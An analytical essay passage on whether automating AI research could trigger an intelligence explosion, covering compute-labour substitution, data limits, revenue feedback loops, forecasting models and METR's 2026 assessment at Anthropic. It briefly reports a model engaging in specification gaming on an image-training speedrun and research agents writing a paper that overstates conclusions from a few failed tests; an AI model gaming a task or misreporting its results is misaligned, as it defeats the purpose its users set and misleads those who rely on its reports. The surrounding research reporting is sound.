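|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar across these checks. But the estimate in the last row is 0.89, and in their theory a value below 1 makes an explosion implausible. The standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could be above or below 1. The optimistic result is therefore less secure than the headline figure of 2.58 suggests.

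The pessimistic estimate has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The estimate also adjusts for training compute, from which they calculated research compute, so its near-zero σ may partly reflect how they built the data.

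Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive because the data are poor and it is unclear whether laboratories need more compute for experiments as their largest models grow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls the evidence mixed. It concludes that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that nobody knows whether they do.

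Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could settle the matter by randomly varying how much labour and compute teams get. This would be expensive, so they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would be cheap but might not be very informative. In the equal-weights example, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2. Few managers could reliably distinguish between these increases, but once labour has grown a hundredfold, research effort is about fifteen times higher with the larger σ.

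### Do small experiments tell researchers enough?

Forethought expects automated researchers to get more out of each experiment. They could remove bugs before a run starts, stop the run as soon as the result is clear, and compare that result with all earlier ones. They could also shift their effort to prompting and fine-tuning, which need little compute, or run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

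Extrapolation may help less than this example suggests, because human researchers already use it. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many, but today's pace of research already includes that benefit. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed saving like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that ever smaller experiments were enough.

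Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. Forethought points out that if researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. But the same algorithms would let a data centre train a much more capable frontier model. If useful experiments have to keep up with the frontier, the number a laboratory can run stays the same. How far compute holds research back therefore depends largely on whether methods that work in small models also work in the largest ones.

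Past progress offers some support for the view that a shortage of compute would hold automated research back. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared modern transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with transformers that lack the improvements developed after 2017 and with LSTMs, an older type of network. They trained the networks at several sizes to see whether better methods save more compute in larger models. They estimate that efficiency rose 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for frontier models. Over seven years, those rates would compound to a 17-fold gain for a laboratory that stayed small and a gain of about 600-fold for one at the frontier.

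Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms eventually stop helping a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. Researchers usually assume that capability depends on algorithmic efficiency (A) multiplied by training compute (T). In their case, it depends instead on the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. If T is 10 and A rises from 5 to 10, capability doubles from 50 to 100. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 100, whereas the usual formula would give 10,000. The laboratory would have to buy more chips to benefit from the better algorithms.

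A good reply is that laboratories may have found methods that suit large models because they were planning to train large models. Few had a reason to look for the best use of a fixed budget. If chips became scarce, researchers would have that reason, and university groups with few chips already do some work of this kind. Economists call such a shift in research in response to scarcity directed technical change. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that rapid improvement on fixed compute may still be possible, but only if research changes direction in this way. We can't tell from the historical record how well that would work, because the compute available to leading laboratories has kept growing.

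### Would automated researchers run out of data?

A laboratory with enough chips could still lack good training data. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2024 study by Ho and others found that most algorithmic progress reduces the amount of data needed to reach a given level of performance. If so, data need not become a bottleneck. The researcher Beren Millidge, however, claims that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, automated research can speed itself up only if AI systems can keep producing better data.

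Developers may be able to overcome a shortage of data for some skills. Filtering low-quality text out of pre-training data seems to give a one-time gain, but developers can keep creating new exercises for reinforcement learning, and AI systems could help design them. This is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a program can mark the answers. It is much harder to write an automatic test for good management or a sensible choice of research topic. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* similarly finds that the data constraint varies substantially between domains. A data shortage may therefore change what AI learns to do more than it slows AI research overall.

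### When AI improves only part of the work

The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect would fade gradually. If AI can improve only half of a training process, a 1% gain in that half at first raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once that half is ten times as efficient, another 1% gain raises overall efficiency by only 0.09%. The spurt then ends unless AI begins to improve the other half too.

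A spurt can also end because a component has little room left to improve, as with code that already uses much of a chip's potential. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by several orders of magnitude and may do so again. Successive spurts in different components could therefore look like one long acceleration, provided that AI becomes useful for the next component before gains in the previous one run out.

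*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies similar reasoning to research tasks. It defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency as the research output it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve. If only efficiency rises, the tasks that AI can't do eventually limit the pace of research, while gains in capability alone spread a fixed stock of chips over more and more tasks.

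Automating the last few tasks speeds up research the most. Suppose a project consists of 100 equally long steps that people have to complete one after another, and AI does its share almost instantly. The project goes ten times as fast if AI can do 90 of the steps, and a hundred times as fast if it can do 99. Automating those nine extra steps therefore multiplies the speed by ten, just as automating the first 90 did. This helps explain why *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* finds that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

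Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if the acceleration were limited to tasks whose answers computers can check, AI might solve long-standing problems in mathematics and find new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields stayed slow. New materials alone could arguably be transformative. But if TAI is expected to arrive through the automation of most jobs, rapid gains in AI research would not prove that it is close.

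### Can AI tell which research is worth doing?

Research judgement, or "taste", is the human contribution that people most often expect to remain scarce. The most direct test of it so far is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI agents one question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first question was about the structure of the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The second was about how to detect that the data in a table have shifted away from what a model was built to handle. The agents could not look up the answers because neither paper was public.

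An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and additional credit for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to correct a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

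The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and both reviewers noted that they resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave up on them too soon when they ran into difficulties. On the second question, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. It had more than a hundred hours left but never tried another approach. It wrote a paper claiming that no such method could work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap" from a few failed tests. On the persona question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

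More feedback didn't help. An AI reviewer rejected the drafts in each of about fifteen rounds and found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later named. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they didn't start again. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

If AI can recognise poor research more reliably than it can produce good research, developers could help automate research by using its verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning. The AI reviewer's performance may be a sign of this ability, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so the test can't distinguish a reviewer that judges quality well from one that rejects everything.

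Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the company's own agent software, and got a similar result. This agent did better in using real-world data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, and most of the money was gone before it began to scale up a promising idea. The failures therefore don't seem specific to one model or one piece of software.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the results, had already answered the questions in their own way, and in some cases were co-authors of the study. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. I find the rejections convincing anyway, because the faults are basic and Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews for others to check. It is less clear what the rejections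 imply for AI companies, because a paper for a top conference has to be original, while a company may make much of its progress by improving scores on well-defined measures. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

Other evidence is more favourable to AI. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic was assessing its own model, and making a good decision is easier than keeping a project on course for a week. The result is compatible with the NeurIPS test, in which the agents also began with sensible choices and their main failure was not recognising when to abandon them.

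Later models have made progress on research tasks with checkable answers. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a forum post, describes a test in which models tried to shorten the training of a small image-recognition network without losing accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the best known solution, which took 1.98 seconds on one chip. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 did, but it also engaged in specification gaming, satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. The test is weak evidence about judgement because the task came with a clear target.

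Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 on a larger set of papers. But Anthropic limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so outside tests could underestimate the AI capabilities available to the company's own researchers.

A lack of judgement may also hold research back less than the rejections suggest, because people can supply it in small amounts. In both runs the agent gave up its most ambitious goal within the first ten hours. A human supervisor who spent an hour reading the early results might have sent it back to try again. If so, one experienced researcher could direct many such projects at once, and a laboratory could do far more research long before AI could work alone. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, although it is closer to how laboratories are likely to use agents soon.

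## What happens when growing compute and automated research reinforce each other?

Dual Engine is Qureshi's scenario in which scaling never stalls and AI also takes over AI research. In it, automated researchers get more chips every year, so they can run more experiments, which would otherwise be in short supply. Better methods also let a company get more out of each chip, which gives it a reason to buy more.

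### Why chips and researchers are worth more together

The gain depends on how easily research labour can replace research compute. The table is for a laboratory in which labour and compute have equal weights and both start at 1. It uses the same formula as before, with σ as the elasticity of substitution.

| Change | Research effort if σ is 0.5 | Research effort if σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the labour, same compute | 2.0 | 30 |
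| Same labour, 10 times the compute | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Both | 18 | 43 |

If labour is a poor substitute for compute, automation and extra chips each roughly double research effort on their own, but together they raise it eighteenfold. If labour is a good substitute, automation accounts for most of the increase, and the extra chips add less than 50% on top. People who expect a shortage of experiments to hold back automated research should therefore be much more sceptical of New Engine, where scaling has stalled, than of Dual Engine.

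Research effort still has a limit in Dual Engine. With σ at 0.5, ten times the compute raises that limit from 2 to 20, and a laboratory close to the new limit again needs more chips. In the long run, its research effort can grow only as fast as its research compute. That could still be fast, since the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

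Research makes chips more valuable by increasing the effective compute each one provides. Suppose a company buys 500,000 more chips after its researchers have made its methods eight times as efficient. The purchase adds as much effective compute as 4 million chips would have added with the old methods.

Whether the company then buys more chips depends on how much more AI its customers use. If AI becomes eight times cheaper to run, prices fall by the same factor, and customers use only four times as much, revenue halves. In 2026, demand was growing faster than capacity, so revenue had not yet fallen this way across the industry, but it still could.

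### Loops with different delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops in AI development, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. Chip technology covers how processors are designed and manufactured. Chip production means building and running more factories, eventually with robots.

A software intelligence explosion needs only the first loop. The paper uses "AI-technology intelligence explosion" for one driven by both software and chip technology, and "full-stack intelligence explosion" for one that chip production also drives. Revenue adds another loop, because a company can spend what it earns on research, chips, or a chipmaker's future output.

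Each loop's delay determines how many times it can repeat before the end of 2035. The delays below are round numbers for illustration, and real ones will vary.

| Loop | What has to happen before AI improves | Illustrative delay | Turns in nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Researchers test a method and use it in the next model | 3 months | 36 |
| Chip technology | Engineers verify a design, a factory makes the chips, and a data centre installs them | 18 months | 6 |
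| Revenue | A company earns or raises money, orders chips and finds a powered site for them | 2 years | 4 or 5 |
| Chip production | Builders put up a factory and fill it with specialised machines | 4 years | 2 |

A factory that an AI company pays for in 2031 might therefore not produce chips until 2035. On a short timeline, money matters mostly because it lets AI companies buy a larger share of what existing and planned factories make. The production loop matters much more to someone who expects TAI in the 2040s.

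The chip loops also affect each other. A new design improves only the chips made after it. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year and owners keep the old ones, 60% of the stock is less than a year old, so a better design can make up most of the stock within about a year of reaching full production. If the stock grows by only 20% a year, new chips make up just 17% of it. AI-designed chips would therefore help less if chip output levelled off.

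The software loop will probably start first, since AI research is done on computers, while a chip factory needs clean rooms, machines and people to install them. But Davidson and colleagues argue that the other two explosions remain possible even if a software explosion never happens or soon levels off. A software loop that fades could still produce AI systems good enough to design chips, which would then have years to do so.

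### When loops that fall short alone add up

The earlier condition for self-sustaining acceleration included only loops that run through algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues extend it to loops that run through money. Y is output, either a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue. T is training compute, D is data, E is compute for experiments, and K is compute for running AI researchers. As before, A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the rate at which it rises, C is capability, and each ε is an elasticity, with the affected variable written first.

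Progress keeps speeding up if three terms add up to more than one:

- **The research loop.** Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms: ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ,A))
- **The loop from output through training compute and data.** More capable AI raises output, which pays for bigger training runs and more data: ε(Y,C) × [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)]
- **The loop from output through research compute.** More capable AI raises output, which pays for experiments and AI researchers, and these find better algorithms: ε(C,A) × ε(Y,C) × [ε(Ȧ,E) + ε(Ȧ,K)] ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ,A))

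The loop through training compute and data can work without better algorithms. If better AI brought in enough money to buy enough chips and data, AI progress could keep accelerating through this loop alone, which would be a pure case of indirect recursive improvement.

A numerical example shows how loops that are too weak alone can pass the threshold together. Suppose the elasticities have these values:

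| Elasticity | Effect of a 1% increase | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| ε(Ȧ,A) | Efficiency on its own further improvement | 0.2 |
| ε(C,A) | Efficiency on capability | 2 |
| ε(C,T) | Training compute on capability | 2 |
| ε(C,D) | Data on capability | 1 |
| ε(Ȧ,C) | Capability on algorithmic improvement | 0.24 |
| ε(Y,C) | Capability on output | 0.1 |
| ε(Ȧ,E) + ε(Ȧ,K) | Research compute on algorithmic improvement | 0.8 |

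The research loop then has a strength of 0.24 × 2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.6. The loop through training compute and data has a strength of 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, and the loop through research compute has a strength of 2 × 0.1 × 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 0.2. The total is 1.1, so progress speeds up, although the research loop alone would fade.

The least familiar input, ε(Y,C), matters most here. It is the extra output that better AI brings, and it appears in both money loops. Cutting it from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the total to 0.85, below the threshold. If it is zero, only the research loop remains.

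Cunningham and colleagues also assume that 1% more output leads to 1% more new chips and data. This is optimistic when chips or electricity are scarce, because extra money may only raise prices. If half of each extra percentage point goes to higher prices, the strength of both money loops halves and the total again falls to 0.85.

The condition also doesn't specify how soon progress would accelerate. A total of 1.1 means that progress eventually accelerates, but 0.5 of that total comes from loops that take years to complete. For the first year or two, such a laboratory would look like one with a research loop of 0.6, and measurements of how much AI helps researchers would suggest a fading loop. Cunningham and colleagues leave the money loops out of their main calibration partly because those loops will be slower. That is reasonable for judging the next year, but less so for the years to 2035.

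### How far does revenue already pay for compute?

Until October 2026, outsiders had to rely on leaks and company statements for the leading AI developers' revenue figures. Anthropic then filed for a stock market listing, which under US rules requires audited annual accounts, though accounts for part of a year can be unaudited. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, so its figures still come from investor calls and anonymous sources.

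| Revenue | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts in the filing, which require an audit |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | Anthropic's interim accounts |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Anthropic's interim accounts |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | An unnamed source |
| OpenAI, annualised, end of September 2026 | About $50 billion | A statement to investors, as reported in the press |
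| OpenAI, annualised, end of November 2026 | About $50 billion | A press report |

Anthropic's 2025 revenue, reported in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), was almost twelve times its 2024 revenue. Its third-quarter revenue in 2026 was again about twelve times the $1.38 billion of a year earlier, a figure reported in ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). OpenAI grew more slowly from a larger base. Its revenue nearly tripled over the same year, according to the source cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

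Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue totals aren't directly comparable. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as a cost, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. In September 2026 many outlets reported annualised revenue of $70 billion for OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced that figure to an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales using Anthropic's method. The lower figure is more useful for the money loop, because OpenAI can't buy chips with a cloud provider's share.

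Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence so far that the loop is operating. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the company's compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a rise from about $4.4 billion to about $18.8 billion. As a share of revenue, compute expenses fell from 170% in the first nine months of 2025 to 57% a year later. Revenue therefore went from covering a bit over half of the compute bill to covering all of it, with money left for staff and other costs.

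Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, which is more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Revenue over the same period would be $68 billion at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic needs revenue growth or more money from investors.

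Investors have paid for most of the growth so far. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). That is nearly seven times its revenue since the start of 2025. Its IPO in November raised another $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A group of chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia and Alphabet, added $26 billion in a private placement. Some of that money will presumably return to them as payment for chips and computing, so it is weaker evidence of outside confidence than the public sale.

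OpenAI depends on investors even more. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* (2026) puts OpenAI's adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion for the third quarter, so the company spent more than two dollars for each dollar it earned.

So the loop that funds chips today runs largely through investors' expectations. Expectations can respond faster than sales, because investors may put up money as soon as a new model looks promising, but expectations can also collapse faster. Cunningham and colleagues suggest studying how the cost of raising money changes when capabilities improve, which would measure this part of the loop more directly than revenue does.

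Late in 2026, there were signs that revenue had become less responsive to better models. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140% to 47%. OpenAI's annualised revenue hardly moved in the two months to the end of November, despite the release of its GPT-6.2 models on 17 November, and the company missed its own target, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gupta's *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*. Two weeks is too short to judge a release, and a billing error had temporarily cut what many subscribers paid for usage. Even so, a better model doesn't always bring in more money quickly, and competition can turn its benefits into lower prices for customers.

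### How strong would the money loops have to be?

Nobody has yet estimated the extended condition, which Cunningham and colleagues list as future work. We can make a rough estimate from their published numbers, in which capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the returns to research are 1. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models goes to researchers' salaries, so we assume compute makes up the other two-thirds of research spending. If we leave out data, the total rises by about 0.11 for each 1% that one more ECI point adds to the budget.

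The research loop's own strength depends on whose account of AI's usefulness we believe.

| How much AI helps technical staff | Research loop | Still missing | Budget gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as productive (Anthropic's engineers) | 0.56 | 0.44 | 4% |
| 2 times (top of METR's survey range) | 0.28 | 0.72 | 7% |
| 1.4 times (bottom of METR's survey range) | 0.14 | 0.86 | 8% |

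For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues cite AI developers' revenue as growing around threefold a year, and Anthropic's as growing much faster. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, their calibration implies that models gain about 15 ECI points a year, so revenue has been rising by a little under 8% per point. If all of that growth came from better models, the loops together would pass the threshold in the first two rows and narrowly miss it in the last.

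But some of the growth would have happened anyway, as firms learned to use models they already had. Better models have to account for a little over half of revenue growth in the first row, which seems quite plausible, and about 90% in the second, which doesn't. The answer again depends mainly on how much to believe the engineers' fourfold figure.

The answer also depends on whether Y means an industry's revenue or the whole economy's output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. Spread over 45 ECI points, that is less than 0.02% per point, which makes both money loops negligible.

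Both results can be right, because an industry can grow much faster than the economy as long as its share of the economy keeps rising. US spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, and three more doublings would bring it to 11%. At roughly that share, AI has to make the rest of the economy grow or the money loops weaken. Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the condition, calls this problem running out of GDP. It means that a growth spurt driven by the money loops could also be temporary.

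However, research that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that users value chatbots at much more than companies earn from them, so developers might be able to charge more. The elasticity could also rise sharply later, because executives are describing the AI they have used, not AI that can do most of a job alone.

Investment must also result in working chips. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. That is small next to the roughly $725 billion that four companies planned to invest in 2026 alone, but if opposition grows with the industry, each dollar will buy less compute.

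### How the integrated models combine the loops

Several teams have built models that simulate some of these loops year by year. The models differ most in what they calculate and what the user has to supply.

| Model | Where compute growth comes from | What AI speeds up | Most sensitive assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | Investment that the user sets, plus better chips | Software research, chip research and the economy | Training compute needed for full automation |
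| GATE (2025) | Investment that the model chooses | The economy, whose output pays for research and chips | The same, and how easily investment can grow |
| AI 2027 (2025) | A separate forecast | Software research | Whether time horizons double ever faster |
| AI Futures Model (2025) | A separate forecast | Coding, then choosing experiments | The ability needed to automate coding, and how fast research judgement improves |

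**Davidson's takeoff model.** Tom Davidson published *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* in 2023 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Users of its model choose how much effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task, and how much less it takes to train AI that can do 20% of them. In each period, spending buys chips, and the available chips and algorithms determine how much effective compute the largest training run uses. That determines what share of tasks AI can do. AI then takes over those tasks in the economy and in research on chips and software, which makes the next run larger.

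The effective compute needed for full automation mostly determines when it arrives, and the gap between that and the compute needed for 20% automation determines how suddenly. If full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, tenfold growth each year would close the gap in four years, and automated research would shorten that. If it needs 100 times as much, closing the gap would take at most two years.

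The main objection is to the first input, because Davidson's central estimate draws partly on comparisons with the human brain, and the RAND review found that modest changes to such comparisons can move dates by decades. Davidson dealt with this by running the model over a very wide range of requirements and concentrating on the speed of the transition. This makes his conclusions about speed less vulnerable to the objection than any date.

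Epoch AI's *GATE: An Integrated Assessment Model for AI Automation* (2025) calculates how much people will invest instead of assuming it. In the model, a forward-looking economy divides its output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software. Larger training runs let AI do more tasks, and running the trained AI supplies the labour to do them. Because the returns to automation are enormous, the simulated economy invests heavily in AI long before AI has paid for itself.

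Real investors don't know that automation will work, and they compete with one another, so they may invest much less than a far-sighted planner would. Epoch AI made very rapid increases in investment costly in its GATE model, which it presents as a tool for exploring how the pieces interact, not as a source of precise forecasts. GATE is therefore better at showing that high investment could be rational than at predicting that it will happen. The objection about real investors has weakened somewhat since 2025, because investors have paid high prices for shares in AI companies that spend more than they earn.

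*AI 2027* first extrapolates either METR's time horizons or progress on benchmarks to predict when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. It then estimates how long humans alone would need to reach each later milestone, and divides that time by how much AI speeds up research. It puts the speed-up at about 5 times with superhuman coders and 25 times with superhuman AI researchers. At 25 times the speed, a step that would take people ten years would take less than five months.

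The most detailed criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a physicist who writes as titotal. In one version of the forecast, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months, whatever the starting horizon. A system with a one-hour horizon then reaches one working month in about 27 months, and a system with a horizon a thousand times shorter, 3.6 seconds, reaches it in about 42. With steady 5-month doublings, the two would take about 37 and 87 months. The formula therefore produces an early date for almost any starting ability, so the data have little effect on the forecast.

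Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted several of the criticisms and revised the model, which moved its dates later. He still defended the assumption that doublings get faster, because an AI able to do year-long projects already has most of the skills needed for two-year ones. This is a sensible reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't justify assuming that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last instead of 3% less.

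The same group, now called the AI Futures Project, released a successor, the **AI Futures Model**, at the end of 2025. It is closer to the economic models in this field. Coding labour and compute produce experiments, research judgement determines how much a laboratory learns from each, and improvements become harder to find. AI first automates coding and later takes over the choice of experiments. The outcome then depends on whether AI's judgement improves fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research. The new model gives later dates than the old one, mainly because AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding.

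The model still has to translate METR's time horizons into the ability to replace programmers, and nobody has measured how research judgement improves with scale. Its developers adjust the results before giving personal forecasts. They acknowledge that many inputs rest on their own judgement and that the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Its compute forecast doesn't rise when automated research succeeds or fall when AI revenue disappoints. For Dual Engine, its dates could therefore be too late if better AI quickly attracts more money and chips, and too early if investors lose patience before research is automated.

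## What do the measurements of 2025 and 2026 say about which pathway is under way?

The scenarios differ in ways that outsiders could, at least in principle, observe. If compute leads, models should improve about as fast as growth in compute allows, and AI should make little difference to research. If automated research leads, models should keep improving even after growth in compute stalls, and AI should do much of the research without help. In Dual Engine, Qureshi's scenario with both forces, compute keeps growing, and the gap between what models can do and what that growth explains keeps widening.

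The best evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, METR staff studied its internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provides most of the readings in the last column.

| What to observe | If compute leads | If automated research leads | If both do | Reading in late 2026 |
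|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does training compute keep growing? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, and METR saw no serious obstacle at Anthropic for the next 12 months |
| Does progress outrun compute by more than it used to? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes at Anthropic, less clearly when the analysis includes other developers' models |
| How much research does AI do unaided? | Little | Most | A growing share | Little so far: AI mainly assists people |
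| Does the speed-up itself grow? | No | Only if the loop is strong | Yes | Unclear after one year of data |

The first row counts against New Spark and New Engine for now, because both begin with a stall in scaling. The second row counts against Straight Path, at least at Anthropic. Dual Engine fits the measurements best, but it requires a strong research loop, and the last two rows don't yet show one.

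### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and that staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw results for models Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October.

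The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year, Anthropic made about as much progress as in the previous two. Considering this alongside its other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

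METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these can't account for how long it has lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress sped up to 1.9 times its old pace, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

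METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no sign that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of several bottlenecks changed more than once as it learned more, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

The result is still relevant to the dispute over experiments. In the pessimistic estimate by Whitfill and Wu, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. If that estimate is right, a laboratory could not double its pace through AI help alone. However, Anthropic may have moved more chips into experiments or into running AI researchers, which METR's statement about training compute does not rule out. Such a shift could produce a burst of progress that ends once the chips have moved.

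### How firm is the estimate?

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR describes what is missing where it can. It says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Members of METR's team also did not fully agree with each other.

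The confidence interval also understates the uncertainty because it assumes one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method. An estimate of 1.1 would mean there was almost no acceleration.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep and 1.4 the better estimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case including the rivals could hide some of Anthropic's progress, and 1.9 would be the better estimate. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

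A more basic problem is that AECI covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Models learn these most easily, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. METR adds that Anthropic may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make any later year look fast. METR also says 1.9 could be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and AECI has at times understated how much AI's real-world effects were growing.

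The case for a lasting acceleration depends heavily on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. A single jump can happen without a lasting acceleration, for example because one model was unusually large. Three unreleased models also lie above the old trend, which is much harder to explain that way, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can test them.

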